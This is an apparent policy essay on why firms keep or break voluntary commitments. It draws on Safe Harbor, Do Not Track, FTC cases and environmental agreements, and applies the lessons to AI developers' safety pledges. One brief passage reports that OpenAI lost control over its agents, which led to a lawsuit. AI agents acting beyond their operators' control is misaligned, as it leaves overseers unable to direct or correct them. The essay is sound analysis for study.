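European law restricts sending people's personal data to countries that don't protect it well enough. In 2000 the EU and the United States agreed on an arrangement called Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive this data. A company publicly promised to follow seven privacy principles, such as telling people how it used their data, and certified to the US Department of Commerce each year that it was still doing so. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all joined. Officials did not inspect a company before adding it to the list of participants.

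In 2008 Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked the whole list. It had 1,597 entries, but 1,109 remained after he removed duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed memberships. Only 348 of these (31 percent) met the basic requirement to offer people an independent way to settle complaints. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. When Connolly repeated the check in 2013, he found 427 false claims.

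Anyone could have found companies that falsely claimed to be in Safe Harbor by comparing their websites with the government's list, but the first enforcement cases came in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. The EU's highest court struck Safe Harbor down in 2015, mainly because American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data, not because companies had lied.

### Do Not Track

In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) backed Do Not Track, a proposal for browsers to send a short signal with every request for a web page. A site that received the signal would stop tracking the user. The signal was easy to build, and the main browsers soon offered it.

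They had not agreed on what a website should do in response. Privacy campaigners wanted companies to stop collecting records of people's browsing. Advertisers thought they could still keep the records for purposes such as market research, as long as they did not use them to choose adverts. In February 2012, at a White House event, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body backed by companies including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, promised to honour the signal within months. That summer Microsoft announced that its new browser would send the signal by default. The alliance replied that its members could ignore the browser's signal, because the user had not chosen to send it.

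A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium spent years trying to define "tracking" for Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in 2013, Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and the group closed in 2019. Google's browser let users send the signal, but Google's websites ignored it. Hardly anyone could be shown to have broken the promise to honour the signal, because "tracking" had no settled meaning.

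A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way technically and has fared better. California's rules define it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that accused it, among other things, of ignoring the signal.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against American companies that break public promises, even when no law required the promise. The FTC Act forbids "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its policy, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A first offence usually leads to an order, often lasting 20 years, and a company that breaks the order can be fined.

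In 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz and filled it with Gmail users' contacts, although it had promised in its privacy policy to ask users before using their information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive, and that Google had also falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor principles. Google settled in 2011, accepting an order that banned it from misrepresenting its privacy practices, including its compliance with voluntary codes, and required an outside audit every two years.

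Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its advertising cookies. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, discovered that Google was bypassing those settings. The FTC alleged that Google had broken an earlier FTC order by misleading Safari users and by falsely claiming to follow an advertising industry code. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting fault, which was a record for breaking an FTC order and about five hours of Google's revenue at the time.

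### Whether this could reach AI promises

The FTC could enforce the 2026 White House accord in the same way, as some of the accord's supporters hope. The signatories made their promises to the government, but the Google case suggests that this is not a major obstacle, because Google had made its promise to an advertising body and repeated it to the public. If an AI developer said on its website that an external auditor was checking its controls when there was no auditor, the FTC would have a straightforward case.

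Most AI promises would be harder to use in a deception case. "Responsibly" is too vague to mislead anyone, and a company that says it "will aim to" do something hasn't claimed that it will. To treat a broken promise as deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or kept making the claim after it had stopped being true. A developer that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, is fairly safe. A company could also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a board committee, although the committee might matter a lot to a hospital or bank buying the same model.

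Some companies would claim a right to free speech. Nike tried this when an activist sued it in California over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's highest court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

The evidence needed to show that a developer broke a promise would depend on the promise. Connolly could check companies' promises with just a list, and Mayer with just a browser. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer ran its safety tests or kept its model weights secure. The FTC can demand internal documents once it opens an investigation, but it would first need a reason to open one, such as a leak or a failed audit.

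A lack of political will may be the largest obstacle to FTC enforcement. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, and he would be suing companies over a document that the president has praised. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 told the FTC to reconsider earlier cases that might burden AI companies, and that December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The Cato Institute raises the possibility that courts could, over time, treat the accord as the industry's normal standard and apply it to developers that never signed, which would depend less on the FTC.

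States can act without the FTC, since most have similar laws against deception. California is already using its law to sue OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company did not follow its own policies.

### Who counted

| Scheme | Who checked | How often | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech code | Charities and public bodies, by reporting posts | Eight official rounds in nine years, with none between 2022 and 2025 | Published scores for each company, and yearly audits since 2025 |
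| Disinformation code | The companies, in their own reports, which researchers then assessed | Company reports every six months from 2023 | Public criticism; the audits are new |
| Safe Harbor | The companies, by certifying themselves; Connolly checked independently | Self-certification every year; Connolly's checks in 2008 and 2013 | FTC orders against a few dozen companies, starting in 2009 |
| Do Not Track | Nobody, officially | Never | Nothing |

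Of the four codes, the hate speech code had the best measurements and is the only one with a clear record of improvement. Its target stayed at half of all reports even after the companies had reached 90 percent, so they could slow down a great deal without missing it. If the target had risen to match the best result so far, the decline would have been a breach.

An outside group could test AI developers in a similar way. It could use ordinary accounts to send each released model a standard set of dangerous requests, on dates the developer doesn't know, and publish the share that got past the safeguards. Such tests would cover only the safeguards on public products, not the promises about protecting model weights or about models that a company uses internally.

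## When firms keep voluntary agreements

Economists mostly explain why firms keep some voluntary promises and neglect others by looking at costs. A firm compares what it would spend on keeping a promise with what it risks by breaking it. The condition below puts that comparison in one line. It simplifies several economic models and matches none of them exactly. A firm keeps its promise if

c ≤ p × (s + q × r)

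where:

- c is the cost of keeping the promise
- p is the chance that someone detects a breach
- s is what the firm then loses in reputation or legal penalties
- q is how much a detected breach raises the chance of regulation
- r is what that regulation would cost the firm

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons. The tests cost $10 million a year. If the public learns that Alder skipped them, Alder loses $5 million in business, and the chance of a law that would cost it $40 million rises by 25 percentage points. A detected breach therefore costs Alder 5 + 0.25 × 40 = $15 million on average. The table shows what Alder does as p and q change.

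| Situation | p | q | p × (s + q × r) | Alder's choice (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see little | 0.2 | 0.25 | 3 | Breaks the promise |
| An auditor has access | 0.9 | 0.25 | 13.5 | Keeps it |
| An auditor has access, but one firm's breach barely moves the government | 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.3 | Breaks it |

In the second row, the auditor deters a breach as long as the chance of detection is above two thirds. In the third row, no auditor could deter one, because even certain detection would cost Alder only $7 million. Alder's breach would still slightly raise the risk of regulation for every other developer, but Alder doesn't bear the harm to them, so it again has a reason to free ride.

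A firm has little reason to break a promise that is cheap to keep. If the tests cost $1 million, Alder would run them even with only a 20 percent chance of detection. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the promise required little.

### Bargaining under a threat

The condition treats the promise as fixed, but a threat of regulation also affects how much a firm promises. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter negotiating under the threat of legislation.

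For example, a bill with an even chance of passing would make Alder run ten tests on each model at $4 million each. Without a deal, Alder expects to pay $20 million per model and the government expects five tests. If a voluntary deal lets Alder use its own methods at $3 million a test, Alder will accept up to six tests and the government will want at least five. If the bill's chance of passing is 90 percent, Alder will accept up to twelve tests and the government will want at least nine. The promise can therefore be as demanding as the law when the bill is likely to pass, but a weak threat produces a modest promise that the firm may keep in full.

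The regulator also has to know what the firm would have done anyway. In its guidance on environmental policy, the OECD notes that companies understand their own costs and trends much better than officials do, so they can steer a target towards a level they would have reached without it. The OECD advises governments to publish a "business-as-usual" forecast before negotiating. For AI, officials would need to know which tests a developer already planned to run.

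Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that many economists expect voluntary programmes to work best under a strong threat of regulation. But governments may choose agreements where they can't make such a threat. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that an agreement may be a weak tool that officials use because political opposition has ruled out a tax. If so, a poor average record for agreements partly reflects the hard cases in which governments try them.

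### Tests of the threat

Researchers were able to compare voluntary commitments with the threat of regulation in metal finishing, the trade of plating and coating metal parts. The EPA proposed limits on waste water from metal-working plants in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. At the end of 1997 it launched a voluntary programme with the industry's trade associations. Plants that joined promised to meet seven goals by 2002, such as using 25 percent less energy and releasing 90 percent less of certain organic chemicals than in 1992.

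Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, followed 65 members and 134 non-members. Plants that expected to benefit were more likely to join, so the researchers used each plant's predicted likelihood of joining instead of its actual membership. Over the whole period, the threat of regulation was associated with significant cuts in air emissions at both members and non-members, while membership added little, if anything. In the later years, members cut their emissions more than non-members did.

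The EPA exempted the industry from the final rule in 2003, after its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent workshops. The plants had therefore cleaned up partly in response to a rule that never applied to them. This is good evidence that firms respond to the q × r part of the condition, but weaker evidence that a threat makes firms keep promises, because plants that had promised nothing also responded.

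The programme may have added so little because, for four of its seven goals, the EPA had no easy way to find a plant that had fallen behind. An independent centre surveyed members every year but did not let the agency identify individual plants, and the public register of toxic releases covered only the other three goals.

In Denmark, energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement to save energy paid a lower energy tax, but had to pay the full tax if they failed to keep the agreement. *Effectiveness energy covenants* (Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of 3,762 Danish companies, of which only 60 had signed. The signatories cut their energy use by 9 percent between 1993 and 1997, or 6 percent after allowing for the lower tax. According to the OECD, New South Wales has a similar scheme for pollution licences. A polluter that promises to cut its emissions within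 three years pays a reduced fee at once, and repays the reduction with interest if it fails.

These schemes add a large, automatic sum to s. The government doesn't need to pass a law after a breach, and a firm that breaches loses money whatever the rest of the industry does.

Larger surveys disagree about how much design matters. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, scored 161 voluntary schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many firms took part. Its report *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015) found that 82 percent did poorly on at least one of these measures. Of the schemes that ran under a credible threat of regulation or alongside other policies, 34 percent had no low scores on the measures assessed, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

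The gap is large, but the charity campaigns for environmental law. It could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures because it lacked information on the others. Its comparison group also includes schemes for which it simply found no information about threats. In most cases it could not tell whether a scheme had caused any change.

Dijkgraaf and colleagues studied 78 agreements on energy and climate in 24 rich countries between 1978 and 2006. They tested whether a country's energy use, carbon emissions or share of renewable power improved when it had more agreements, controlling for energy prices, subsidies and regulations. Of 2,246 estimates of the agreements' effect, 92 (about 4 percent) were statistically significant in the expected direction, which is no more than chance would produce. For energy prices, which include taxes, the share was 65 percent. Agreements with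 explicit goals, sanctions or outside validation did no better than the others.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that good design makes voluntary agreements work. It doesn't refute the Danish result, because a 9 percent saving at 60 companies could be too small to show up in national statistics. Counting agreements is also a crude measure, since strict and lax agreements in the same category count equally. The two surveys can both be right if threats persuade firms to meet their targets but the targets are too soft to change national totals much. That fits the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 review of case studies, which concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low".

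### Free riding and who joins

Dawson and Segerson (2003) explain in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that a threat against a whole industry gives each firm a reason to let others do the work. Some firms may still do it, though. Suppose ten firms will each face a law costing them $40 million unless the industry meets a target, and meeting it costs $100 million in total. Three firms could split that cost at about $33 million each, which is less than the law would cost them. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then face $50 million each and give up, and the law would follow. A fourth firm has no reason to join, since the three will meet the target without it. The other seven firms therefore avoid the law and pay nothing.

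This works for pollution because cuts add up, so three firms can make the cuts for all ten. It works much less well for AI safety, because if three developers guard their model weights carefully and a fourth does not, a thief will steal from the fourth.

Firms also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, attributes this to the public's difficulty in telling clean companies from dirty ones. A firm that breaks its promise therefore bears only part of the damage, which lowers s and gives its rivals a motive to police it. Jennifer Nash, a researcher on industry codes, observes that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. An association that regulates its members risks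 losing them, since firms can enjoy many benefits of its lobbying without belonging.

Some firms join voluntary agreements only for the reputation. Lenox classifies companies by whether they join a code and whether they comply with it, and calls those that join without complying "laggards". To test what keeps laggards out, Lenox and Nash compared the codes of four American trade associations in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). More polluting firms tended to join unless the code carried an explicit penalty, such as expulsion. With only four codes, the study can't separate the effect of the penalty from other differences between the industries, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, which expelled nobody, fits the pattern.

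Outsiders can also judge a firm partly by when it joined. Dijkgraaf and colleagues summarise a study of 133 American electricity companies, 82 of which had joined a climate programme. Early joiners cut their carbon emissions per unit of power by 7.5 percent a year, while those of late joiners rose by a comparable amount. The study concluded that the late joiners were benefiting from the green image that the early ones had created. The White House AI commitments of 2023 show a milder version of this pattern, though the first signatories probably had better habits to begin with.

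### Inspection and escalation

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines when promises to self-regulate change conduct, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these plants had told the EPA that they were auditing themselves, under a policy that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations.

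Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. This fits the condition, since inspections raise p. But plants were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel think that a direct threat can weaken a company's own wish to comply. Another possible explanation is that companies that act only when threatened care less from the start.

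Short and Toffel's result doesn't contradict the metal-finishing study. In that study, the threat was a rule for a whole industry, whereas Short and Toffel looked at pressure on particular plants to make a commitment. Governments that want sincere promises may therefore do better to inspect all companies than to pressure one already in trouble into signing.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a company doesn't cooperate, and can finally take away its licence. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down. Most enforcement stays near the base because companies know that penalties can escalate. A regulator with only the most extreme penalty is in a weak position because companies doubt that it will use that penalty for a small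 offence.

American federal policy on AI lacks the middle of this pyramid. The 2026 White House accord, which carries no penalties, is at the base, and the Commerce Department's power to suspend a model, which it used against Claude Fable 5, is at the top. If a signatory of the accord hires its auditor two months late, suspending its models would be out of proportion, and there is no obvious smaller step.

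Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state punishes breaches. California's SB 53 follows nearly the same plan but omits an important step, in which a regulator approves the rules first and sends back any that are too weak.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition is based on a company acting as a single decision-maker with fixed aims, but some of its staff may want to keep a promise whether or not the condition holds. If so, the promise would last while those people have authority inside the company and weaken after they leave, even if p, s, q and r stay the same.

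Some evidence supports this account. Google's weapons clause followed a staff protest, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 although no commitment required it to. Brouhle and colleagues mention a study of Climate Wise, a voluntary American energy programme, in which participants' fuel savings did not last beyond the programme's first years. Their enthusiasm may have faded, or they may have run out of cheap ways to save more fuel. Other evidence counts against the account. Google later deleted its clause, and the experiment on a code of ethics for software engineers found no effect on their decisions. Lenox expects purely altruistic restraint to be rare because shareholders replace managers who give up profits, though private firms whose few owners accept lower returns may be an exception.

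Another account is that companies act early on promises that may later become law, then lobby for rules that reward what they have already done. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* gives the example of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level. In explaining why the company had testified in favour of compulsory climate legislation, an Alcoa executive stressed that a law handing out emissions permits should give credit for past progress.

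If this account is right, companies should support laws that require what they already do and resist laws that require more. The AI record fits fairly well. Safety frameworks began as company policy, then became part of the Seoul commitments, and later of the European code and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it became law. Google withdrew from the European promises on fact-checking when they were about to gain legal weight. The account is less useful for predicting what happens to promises that no company wants to see in law, such as the pledge to pause.

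Going first has a drawback for companies. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, show that a firm's voluntary effort may prevent a law, but if it doesn't, regulators may demand more of that firm than of others because it has revealed that it can do more. For example, officials might tell a developer that waits six weeks for better safeguards that it could wait twelve. This could make firms hide what they are able to do.

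### Promises that delay law

The third rival account is that firms make promises to stop laws from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to campaigners and winning it would cost them 20. They would campaign and gain 10. If the industry voluntarily gives them 12, the law is worth only another 18, which is less than the cost of winning it, so they don't campaign. They get less than half of what the law would have given them, but they end up with 12 instead of 10.

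The model predicts more voluntary action where campaigners are strong. Brouhle and colleagues report that Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in the United States, where firms cut toxic releases faster in states whose conservation groups had more members. Those states may also have had stricter officials or customers who cared more about the environment, so membership is only a rough measure of the threat.

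In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether voluntary programmes weaken support for regulation, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Modest programmes reduced support for stricter government rules in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured opinions about described programmes rather than votes in a legislature. Still, the result suggests that a weak promise from a whole industry can be more politically useful than a strong promise from one company.

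On this account, the cost condition can stop holding after firms sign. The threat of a law persuades them to sign, but if their signatures make the law less likely, q × r shrinks just as they start to incur c. In September, a company could fully intend to keep its promise, then have no reason to by spring. A government can prevent this by keeping the bill under consideration or by writing automatic penalties into the agreement, as in Denmark.

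Voluntary promises can serve as drafts of later law in some places and delay it in others. Carmakers' promises postponed European limits on carbon dioxide for about a decade but did not prevent them. The European Union and California both passed AI laws after companies had made promises, so the promises did not block regulation there. In Washington, the Senate talks had already stalled, so a better test of the 2026 accord will be whether senators cite it as a reason to let the bill drop.

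### How the terms differ for AI

With only a handful of leading developers, one company's conduct can change policy, so q can be high. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents led to a state lawsuit and helped put a clause about hacking into the accord. But governments were reacting to an accident. When Mistral and Zhipu failed to publish their safety frameworks, little happened to them. Anyone could see that breach, so p was close to 1, but easy checking is of little use if nobody acts on the result. Keeping the promise would have taken little effort, so by the condition, the two firms must have expected to lose almost nothing by breaking it.

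**Rising stakes.** The value of a leading model has grown so fast that a promise can become many times more expensive after a company makes it. Return to Alder with its auditor, and let its business grow tenfold. The promised tests hold up each release, and the delay now costs far more in lost sales. Suppose that keeping the promise costs $100 million a year instead of 10, and regulation would cost $400 million instead of 40, but the penalty and lost reputation stay at $5 million:

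- before: 0.9 × (5 + 0.25 × 40) = 13.5, which is more than 10, so Alder keeps the promise
- after: 0.9 × (5 + 0.25 × 400) = 94.5, which is less than 100, so Alder breaks it

Fixed penalties, such as SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, deter companies less as the industry grows. The European fines avoid this problem because they rise with turnover. Growth may also help explain why companies still publish safety frameworks but have weakened their pledges to pause, since a pause costs a larger company more, while writing a document costs about the same at any size.

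**Weak checks.** Outsiders can check whether a report exists but little else, so p is low for most other promises. An auditor with access raises p for promises about procedures, such as running a test or limiting who can reach the weights. An auditor helps less with a promise to keep risk "acceptable", because even one who sees everything may not be able to tell whether the company broke it.

The economic models assume a regulator that wants stricter rules but lacks the votes or the information to impose them. An American administration that wants to stay ahead of China may not want a developer to slow down. For a pause pledge, q could then be zero, or even negative if officials would welcome the breach. But the government and the developer largely agree on guarding model weights against foreign spies, and a company that failed to do so could expect a harsh response.

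The same government can also change its position within days without passing a law, as it did over Claude Fable 5, so a developer can't estimate r from the bills before Congress alone. It also has to guess what officials might do after the next incident, and that uncertainty may make companies more careful about promises to officials than about promises to the public.
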